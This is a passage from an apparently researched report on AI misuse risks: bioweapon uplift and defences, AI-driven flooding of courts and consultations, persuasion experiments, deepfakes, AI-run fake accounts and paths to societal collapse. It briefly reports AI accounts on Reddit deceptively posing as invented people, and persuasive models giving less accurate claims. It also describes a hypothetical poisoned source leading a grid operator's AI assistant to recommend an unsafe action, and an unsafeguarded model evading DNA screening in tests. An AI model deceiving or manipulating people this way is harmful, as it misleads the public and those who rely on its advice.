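|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus | 1.25 per cent | 12 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4 per cent | 4 per cent |

Safeguards would thus remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. But in that scenario the law requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, developers prevent users from getting past their models' safeguards, and the most capable models are closed. The 0.4 per cent estimate doesn't apply to a world where anyone can download such a model.

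These estimates are also less reliable than they look. The experts gave a slightly lower risk for a model that lets half of all non-experts make a virus than for one that does well on a written test, though the first would be far more dangerous. Most of them also thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but o3 had already done so. Taken literally, their answers put the risk at 1.5 per cent a year with the AI of spring 2025.

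A later survey suggests a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were the least accurate. They expected 30 per cent to succeed even without AI, which counts against the suspicion that specialists exaggerate how hard their work is, though only 17 virologists took part.

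Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the risk in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This survey also counted accidents and outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, and to 1.3 per cent if half succeeded with AI. In their view, making beginners ten times as successful would increase the risk about fourfold. That is reasonable if much of the present risk comes from accidents and trained people, and if many beginners would still fail to obtain materials or release the agent.

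*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a higher estimate for attackers who work alone. In its estimate, AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, all of them very uncertain.

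If 2027 passes without an epidemic, that would hardly favour either the low or the high estimates, because even the high ones imply that an epidemic in any one year is unlikely. Another laboratory trial would provide much more evidence.

### Can defence keep up with attack?

Even a small chance of success is alarming if defenders respond much more slowly than attackers can act. Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any previous vaccine. Moderna finalised its design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until December, and most people in the poorest countries waited at least another year.

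An attacker may also need months or years, as Aum did, but can work in secret and choose the disease. Defenders have to prepare for many diseases, and can start on a specific vaccine only once they know which one they face. If AI cut the attacker's work from years to weeks and the defenders' from eleven months to six, defenders would be better off than in 2020, but the epidemic would still begin long before the vaccine arrived.

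People who think the danger is exaggerated point to several obstacles and defences, only some of which depend on preventing the public from downloading the best models.

**Practical skill** is the oldest of these. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that basic techniques take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to serious harm need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

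The Active Site trial suggests that beginners will take longer to put those skills together than Jia and colleagues expect. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with everything supplied. But a barrier that one beginner in twenty gets past offers little protection if many people try, and AI is improving fastest at diagnosing failures, the part that used to take years. An open-weight model would give that help to anyone who could run it, with no developer monitoring its use. The need for practical skill is probably the obstacle that will weaken most as such models improve.

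**Screening of DNA orders** doesn't depend on who controls the AI, because it acts on a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to this analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but against a state programme governments mostly have to rely on deterrence. Once a capable open-weight model is public, information is much harder to cut off, so defence has to rely more on controlling materials.

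DNA screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't. Gounder points to gaps in this screening and in American rules on risky research. Suppliers also have to keep their methods up to date. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards often succeeded in a test of evading screening, though the public version refused every request. Screening should therefore remain effective as open-weight models spread, but only if governments require it and suppliers test it against the models attackers can get.

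**AI-aided medicine** is the defence against a biological weapon that wide access strengthens most directly, since researchers in poorer countries could use a free model to look for treatments. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in days, but trials, manufacturing and approval took nearly all the rest of the year. AI may shorten some of that work, for example by choosing better candidates or planning trials, but doctors still have to give people the vaccine and wait to see whether it is safe. In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they met that goal, an outbreak with 100 people infected when the threat is identified would grow to about 1.6 million infections after 14 weeks if infections doubled every week.

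**Surveillance** might reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise a new disease. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and AI can help to analyse the samples. If infections double weekly, detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier means that the response begins when one eighth as many people are infected. The spread of open-weight models doesn't weaken this defence. But a warning saves lives only if the authorities believe it and act, and many governments didn't use the weeks of warning they had about COVID-19 in early 2020.

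**Clean air and protective equipment** can protect people from a disease that spreads through the air, even if nothing else is known about it. Ventilation and filters remove germs from rooms, and good masks keep people from breathing them in. If each infected person would normally infect two others, measures that prevent 60 per cent of infections bring that number down to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. Measures that only slow the outbreak are still valuable. In the 14-week example, if infections doubled every two weeks instead of every week, about 13,000 people would be infected by the time the vaccine was ready, rather than 1.6 million.

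This defence holds up best if open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because a better model gives an attacker little help against a mask that fits. But few places have it. A government could stockpile masks for nurses, power station staff and delivery drivers within months, but improving the air in a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take years. In biology, open-weight models appear to trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so work on air quality would have to begin well before a closed model appears that can guide a beginner through the whole process.

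## Can institutions and public debate cope when convincing content costs almost nothing?

AI has made it nearly free to write a lawsuit, an objection or a bug report, and some of the institutions that receive them have started to restrict what they will read. None of the institutions described here has stopped working. The effect on what the public believes is harder to measure. AI can change people's opinions in conversation, but researchers who studied the 2024 elections found little evidence that AI-made content changed any result.

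Overloading institutions and misleading the public are separate problems. Thousands of letters can overwhelm an office even if they are all honest and accurate, and a single false video can mislead a country without adding much to anyone's workload.

### Effort as a filter

Suing someone or objecting to a new building used to take hours of writing. Few people bothered, so offices could promise to read everything. The effort kept out people with trivial complaints, but also people with good ones who wrote badly or had no time.

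Chatbots remove most of that effort. Holly Wickens, who handles letters and emails for a Labour MP in Britain, calls the change since 2024 an avalanche and says AI had some part in half of the emails the office gets, according to *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's summary of a report in that newspaper. Researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin and two other organisations call this "agentic flooding". Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes the rise partly to AI, but also to housing reform and greater awareness of rights.

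Most of these writers aren't misusing AI. Overload can happen when a great many people use it sensibly for their own purposes, so it doesn't depend on the second step of the argument, that some people misuse AI.

### Why overload comes suddenly

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day on average, and cases arrive at random and vary in how long they take. If *a* cases arrive each day, the average case spends 1/(100 − *a*) days in the office, including waiting time.

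| Arrivals a day | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 110 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by about 10 cases a day |

Four more arrivals a day would hardly affect an office that already gets 80, but at an office that gets 95 they would make the average case take five times as long. Managers who see only a slow rise in letters may not realize they are running out of time until shortly before the backlog appears.

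Longer letters can overload an office just as more letters can. If each case takes 10 per cent longer to read, an office that could handle 100 a day can handle only about 91, so it falls behind on 95 arrivals a day that it used to cope with. But small improvements also have large effects. If an office with 99 arrivals a day finds a quick way to deal with a fifth of them, the rest take about 0.05 days each instead of a full day.

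Real offices can also work overtime, put urgent cases first or read less carefully. Overload may therefore show up first as worse decisions, which are harder to notice than a backlog.

### Courts

The best measurements come from American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. For most of that time, about 11 per cent involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year, when people filed about 41,500 such cases, compared with an average of 23,200 a year before AI. The increase was in cases that mainly require writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints, with hardly any in fields like patents.

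The average self-represented case also creates more work for courts. By spring 2025 it produced 23 docket entries (the motions, responses and orders a court records) in its first 180 days, up from 17. Because there were also more cases, the number of these entries per court was 158 per cent higher than before AI.

Yet federal courts still finished about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. They apparently had some spare capacity, or made some by spending less time on each document.

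How much of the increase is due to AI is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debts grew, and that federal agencies cut back their own enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. It also questions the reliability of the software that Shah and Levy used to find AI-written text in 18 per cent of complaints sampled in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* supports that doubt, reporting that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers recalibrated their detectors using filings that cite invented cases, which almost certainly came from AI, and found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California.

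The timing suggests that AI is a major cause. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 points a year afterwards. Debt alone would probably not cause such a sharp change, but the cuts in enforcement may explain part of the jump in 2025.

Easier access to court is a gain if people with good claims can now bring them, but the evidence on that is mixed. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that looked AI-written cited more legal authorities than others, yet courts dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. Georgetown Law's response notes that self-represented people lose slightly less often than before ChatGPT and settle slightly more often. Both findings can be true, since people who sue only because AI made it possible may have weaker cases, while others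 use the same tools to present a sound case better. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that outright victory without a lawyer remains "very, very, very rare".

Judges have responded mostly by punishing bad filings and limiting persistent filers. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with errors made by AI. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that one Oregon lawyer had to pay $109,700. Fines like that may deter lawyers, but many people who represent themselves have little money to lose.

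One such plaintiff, who was living in his car, used ChatGPT and Claude to file a complaint with 50 additional documents. Court staff had to read and record them all before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, Schiltz ordered staff to shred anything further the man sent and called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Figures on how quickly courts finish cases don't yet support so strong a conclusion. Shredding papers unread also risks destroying a valid claim.

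### Public consultations

Governments ask for comments on proposed rules partly to learn facts and partly to learn how many people object. Making comments easier to write mainly makes the count of objections less reliable.

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Its proposals normally attract fewer than ten. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for such campaigns. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails.

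Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign, and the board had other reasons to hesitate. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge the rules in court and the campaign organiser's claim that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The underlying weakness was that anyone could send an email in someone else's name, and the regulator is considering a secure website for comments that would address this.

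Public comment systems were vulnerable to fake submissions before today's chatbots existed. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. AI can word each comment differently, so officials can no longer find a fake campaign by looking for identical comments.

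Most federal consultations in the United States seem healthier than these cases suggest. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments, found that commenters address specific provisions and bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11 to 26 per cent of the time. A few consultations could still be badly flooded without noticeably changing averages over so many comments.

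In the English planning system, one person can produce a large number of objections. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* reports that one resident sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails against a housing scheme in the Midlands, including a 160-page "report" on the developer's 35-page transport statement. A property company's chief executive invented neighbours and had AI write their objections to a London nightclub, according to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*. He pleaded guilty, but the court gave him a conditional discharge and ordered him to pay little more than £100, which would hardly discourage a developer with millions at stake.

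### Software projects and employers

Volunteers maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of reports were AI-written nonsense and that only one in twenty described a real flaw. Three or four people from a team of seven typically checked each report.

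Stenberg first asked people to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after a few reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the reward without shutting out people who wanted to help. Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have been a mistake, because Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

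Employers lose information as well as time. A carefully written application used to show that the applicant was interested and could write. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on a large freelancing website. They estimated that if employers could no longer learn anything from written applications, the most able fifth of workers would get hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This loss would not show up as a backlog, because employers would fill their vacancies as quickly as before, but with less suitable people.

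### Can AI read what AI writes?

The most obvious answer to overload is to use AI to sort letters, which it can do as cheaply as it writes them. RICS Land Journal reports that English councils are trying an AI tool built by Google to help process planning applications. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have built another that summarises objections.

AI works best where it can check something definite. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a simple database search can show that a cited case doesn't exist. But software has to interpret the judgment to detect that a lawyer has cited a real case for a point the case doesn't support.

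A less visible risk is that AI summaries of public comments could leave out some groups' views, and officials who read only the summary wouldn't know. *DOCKET* also tested whether AI models could write comments like those of the public. The models mostly repeated points made by governments and industry and rarely those of unions or individuals, even when told to write as one of them. The test covered only writing, but a model that summarises comments could have the same bias.

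There is good evidence that AI can do parts of this work, but very little evidence yet on whether offices that use it decide faster or more fairly. Simpler measures may achieve as much. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). A length limit works whether or not AI wrote the letter, so nobody has to guess.

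### How well AI persuades

Damage to public knowledge has to be measured by what people believe. The largest experiments come from Britain's AISI, working with several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking, for nine minutes on average, with a model that was trying to persuade them.

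The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. In the same research, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Telling AI models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Using personal details about each person, as many people fear AI will do, added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people persuaded by many factual claims may have heard many false ones.

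Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Further training aimed at persuasion could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to raise the effect of an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Keeping the most capable models closed would therefore do little to stop a determined propagandist.

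Opinions about candidates are harder to change in a country where everyone already knows the candidates. In another large study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters by around 10 points.

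The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people's attention. Suppose 2 per cent of voters have such a conversation, each moves 10 points, and 40 per cent of the change lasts a month. Average opinion across the electorate would then be 0.08 points different after a month. If half of all voters took part, the difference would be 2 points, which could decide a close election if opinions turned into votes. Very few organisations can hold conversations with half a country, but the companies that run the most popular chatbots are among them. Mass persuasion is therefore at least as much a danger of concentrated AI as of widely shared AI.

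### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make it. Biden won easily, and regulators fined the consultant $6 million. The risk is greater when a fake appears too late for anyone to rebut it. Just before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording seemed to capture an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

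Deepfakes also help people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the **liar's dividend**. Once people know video can be faked, a politician caught on camera can say the recording was made with AI. In August 2024, Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally, although thousands of people had been there and journalists had filmed it.

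Suspicion that a video is fake can do harm even if the video is real. At the end of 2018 the president of Gabon, who had been ill for months, gave a televised address in which he looked so stiff that opponents called it a deepfake. Analysts found no evidence that it was. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the address among their reasons, but failed within hours. The president's long absence had caused much of the doubt, so the video was at most one cause of the coup attempt.

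In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal misinformation, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The false claim won back some support among people who had only read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common. If people come to trust video no more than text, the same claim could start to work for scandals caught on video.

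### Fake accounts that AI runs

Propagandists have long paid people to run many fake accounts, so that a few opinions look like many. AI can now do the writing. Researchers at Clemson University studied a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as its earlier ones.

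Convincing text doesn't guarantee an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns that had used its models, and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and it could assess only the campaigns it had caught using its own services.

Later systems can also take part in conversations. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as invented people such as a trauma counsellor, and the researchers reported that no user had suggested AI might be involved. After protests, they didn't publish the results. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of "swarms" of such accounts that keep stable identities, learn what works and make a fringe view look popular. These swarms are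 a forecast, but each ability they would depend on already exists.

A campaign can also do damage by making people doubt an election. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner. There is little public evidence that AI was essential to the campaign. Romania reran the election five months later and the result stood, so the institutions recovered. But many voters had seen judges cancel their choice.

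### Elections and emergencies

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many commentators had predicted a flood of political deepfakes. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 27 AI-made items that spread widely during that year's British, French and European elections, and no evidence that they changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University looked at 78 political uses of AI around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and judged that the makers of the other half could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-made content was less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers identified.

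These findings are reassuring about 2024 but less so about today, because video has become far more convincing and AI agents can run accounts with little help. Small effects on an election are also very hard to detect, because researchers could not separate a shift of half a point from all the other reasons people changed their votes.

False content is more likely to succeed in emergencies, because people want news before reliable sources have any. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC found that the three most-viewed fake videos had been watched more than 100 million times in total. In December 2025, Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half to inspect a railway bridge in Lancaster after a picture, probably made with AI, appeared to show it damaged. The disruption was small, but a hoaxer could cause it again at almost no cost, and Network Rail can't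 safely ignore the next picture.

False claims can cause serious harm without AI. After a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024, people spread a false name for him and falsely claimed he was an asylum seeker. Riots followed in many towns. A few typed sentences were enough because many people were ready to believe the claims.

### Do people believe what they are offered?

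The strongest reason to doubt a collapse of public knowledge is that false content was never scarce. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that most people see little misinformation because they don't look for it, so producing more of it changes little. A study of Twitter during the 2016 American election supports them, finding that 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to false news sources. Their argument is well supported for fake articles that people have to seek out, but weaker for AI accounts that join conversations people are already having, and for emergencies, when demand for any news is high.

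Sceptics also expect people to turn to sources they trust. Filipe Campante and colleagues tested this with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* by showing some readers how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones. Those readers trusted all news less, including the newspaper's, but visited its website more often, and fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. A trustworthy source becomes more valuable when fakes are common. But these were readers of a respected newspaper, and some people have no such source they trust.

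AI can correct false beliefs as well as create them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a model argue with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The model worked by giving people specific facts, the method that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive. Whether such conversations leave people better informed therefore depends on who instructs the model and whether anyone checks its facts.

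## Could these harms add up to the breakdown of a society?

No society has broken down because of what people did with AI, and most countries' institutions have survived blackouts, cyberattacks and epidemics. The clearest case of fraud leading to a collapse of public order is Albania in 1997, where at least half the population had money in failing pyramid schemes and many people already thought the government had rigged an election. The last two steps of the argument, that harm happens faster than a society can repair it and that public order then collapses, therefore have much less support than the claim that capabilities spread. They are most plausible for states that are already fragile.

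### When damage outruns repair

A country can withstand constant damage if it repairs things as fast as they break. But repair work depends on things that can also break. For example, an engineer restoring a power station needs a working phone, fuel and eventually a wage.

To illustrate, let *x* be the share of a country's essential services that are out of order, and suppose that each week repair crews restore a share of all services equal to

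0.4 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

The formula includes *x* because crews can repair only what is broken, and 1 − *x* because they work more slowly when fewer other services are running. Repair is fastest, at 10 per cent a week, when half of all services are down. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| New damage each week | Share out of order once damage and repair balance | Further share a sudden blow must disable to prevent recovery |
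|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 28 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 9.9 per cent | 45 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 11 per cent | No balance, and everything eventually fails | – |

With damage at 5 per cent a week, life is uncomfortable, but only an enormous shock could stop the country recovering. At 9.9 per cent, damage and repair still balance, but losing another tenth of all services would start a decline that repair crews couldn't stop. Gradual damage therefore reduces the size of the shock a country can survive.

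Help from abroad can restore the balance between damage and repair, because foreign crews bring their own fuel and money for wages. If they repair 3 per cent of services a week, a country that suffers 11 per cent damage a week can settle with 28 per cent of its services out of order, provided that help arrives before most have failed. Real governments also restore hospitals first, arrest attackers and fix the weaknesses that let them in, so the illustration makes collapse look easier than it is.

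A society could break down through a single catastrophe, a cascade of failures in linked systems, or a gradual loss of trust and of the state's ability to do its work.

### A single catastrophe

An engineered epidemic is the most likely way for a few people to cause damage that repair crews could not fix. Yet past epidemics have killed enormous numbers of people without ending public order. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the years after 1347. Most kingdoms survived, and in 1349 the English government could still issue a law holding down wages. In late 1918 influenza killed about a fifth of the people of Western Samoa within two months. The islands' administration survived, but New Zealand, which governed them, had let an infected ship dock, and anger over this later strengthened an independence movement.

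But most people in those societies grew their own food. A modern city relies on specialists for food, water and power, and would be in trouble within days if too many drivers and engineers were ill or afraid to go to work. Covid-19 was only a mild test of this, because it killed mostly older people and most essential workers could keep working. Nobody has seen a modern economy lose a tenth of its workforce in a few months, so it is uncertain whether order would fail even if someone made such a disease with AI's help.

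### A cascade through linked systems

Power, payments, phones and hospitals depend on one another, so a small failure can spread. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault silenced the alarms in the control room. Within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

Failures can also spread between organisations that merely use the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments around the world. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI could create more of these hidden links, because many operators may rely on the same models and data. They imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant draws on manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, the assistant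 recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays the repair.

That example is hypothetical, and the real cascades were short. According to CrowdStrike, 97 per cent of the affected machines were working again within a week. But an attack can be harder to recover from than an accident, because an attacker can cause new failures while engineers repair the old ones.

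By the end of 2023 Russia had destroyed, damaged or occupied about half of Ukraine's electricity generating capacity, but the Ukrainian state continued to function. However, Ukraine had foreign money and equipment, and people may tolerate hardship better when an invader causes it than when their own government seems to be at fault.

### Blackouts with and without looting

Three large blackouts suggest that losing power does not by itself make people turn on one another.

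| Blackout | When it began | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 1977 | About 9.30 in the evening | Up to 25 hours | People looted or damaged about 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with over 1,000 fires, and police made over 3,700 arrests |
| New York, August 2003 | Shortly after 4 in the afternoon | Up to about 29 hours | Scattered looting, and fewer arrests than on a normal day |
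| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Around midday | Less than a day in nearly all areas | Little crime, although trains, phones and card payments failed |

New York had nearly gone bankrupt two years before the 1977 blackout and had laid off thousands of police officers. Unemployment was very high in the poor districts where most of the looting happened. The timing also mattered, because shopkeepers had gone home by half past nine at night, when the lights went out. The 2003 blackout began in the late afternoon, when many were still in their shops and could guard them. New York's 1965 blackout also began in the late afternoon and led to little looting. Three or four cases are too few to separate the effect of grievance from the effect of unguarded shops.

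Even in 1977 the city government kept working, and the disorder ended when the power returned. Puerto Rico's much longer blackout after Hurricane Maria in September 2017 is a better test of whether slow repair leads to breakdown. Some residents had no electricity for almost a year, and researchers at George Washington University estimated nearly 3,000 extra deaths in the first five months. Many people left the island, but its institutions survived with federal help, which suggests that slow repair can kill thousands of people without ending public order.

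### How people behave in disasters

Sociologists have found that crowds rarely panic after a disaster, although films usually show them doing so. Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States in 1963, concluded from decades of fieldwork that most survivors behave sensibly and help one another, often before any official arrives. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues found the same among survivors of the 2005 London bombings. People trapped in dark, smoky trains mostly comforted and helped strangers, and few behaved selfishly.

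Officials can make a crisis worse by expecting panic. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the media repeated rumours of murders in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands were sheltering. The mayor moved much of the police force from rescuing people to stopping looters. Investigators later found no evidence of any murder in the Superdome. Some looting was real, but exaggerated fear of violence slowed the rescue. AI makes it easy to produce convincing pictures of violence that never happened, so a hoaxer could do more harm by misleading the authorities than by frightening the public.

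One exception to the general rule is the widespread looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix after a hurricane in 1989, which Quarantelli linked to deep inequality and a weak police force. Disaster research has mostly covered emergencies that last days or weeks and leave neighbouring regions able to help, so it is weaker evidence about a failure that affects a whole country for months.

### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

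Criminals disabled much of Costa Rica's government for two months in 2022. The ransomware attacks began on 17 April, three weeks before a new president took office. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* records that two gangs, Conti and Hive, targeted 27 public institutions. The finance ministry lost its tax and customs systems, and health staff couldn't open medical records.

Local 10's *Costa Rica chaos a warning that ransomware threat remains* (2022) reports that Conti, the ransomware group that attacked Costa Rica, said it wanted to overthrow the government. The outgoing president thought the group meant to "threaten the stability of the country in a transition situation", according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). Conti demanded $20 million, which the government refused to pay.

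The state found ways to manage without its computers. It postponed a tax deadline and agreed with unions to advance the pay of 3,160 teachers whose wages had not arrived. Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain helped restore services. The new president took office on schedule and declared a national emergency, and public order did not collapse.

The cost was still high for a small country. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024) estimates it at 2.4 per cent of annual GDP. Another World Bank document gives a similar figure, about $1.6 billion, based on losses of $30 million a day for 56 days. That calculation appears to use the same daily loss throughout, so it probably overstates the total. Costa Rica's economy still grew by more than 4 per cent that year.

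Costa Rica's experience is unusual mainly in scale. Vergara Cobos reports that over half of developing countries have at least one publicly disclosed cyber incident affecting critical infrastructure each year. Worldwide, disclosed incidents grew by 21 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, a more than fivefold increase. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting, but governments have still withstood a large rise in attacks, which makes it less likely that a further rise of similar size would cause a government to collapse.

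### Slow erosion

Scholars of collapse mostly look for weaknesses that were present before the final shock. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of social complexity, which includes specialised jobs, layers of government and long-distance trade. He argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials and soldiers. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has little left for an emergency. Rome, for instance, paid for its growing army partly by reducing the silver in its coins, which contained hardly any by the 260s.

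Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. *Goliath's Curse* (2025), his history of collapse over about 5,000 years, argues that ruling groups make societies fragile by taking too much from everyone else. Many ordinary people were better off after an empire fell, because they no longer paid its taxes. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, since states now have nuclear weapons and few people know how to grow their own food.

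In Tainter's theory, misuse of AI could contribute to collapse if each new identity check, spam filter and fraud team adds to the cost of keeping ordinary life going. But AI can also make administration cheaper, so it isn't clear that the total cost will rise. Tainter's and Kemp's theories are both easier to apply to societies that have already collapsed than to ones that might collapse. Neither Tainter nor Kemp gives a level of cost or inequality at which collapse becomes likely.

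The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, many smaller harms weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers on AI catastrophe instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have been building up for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of deepfakes have left too little trust for governments to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.
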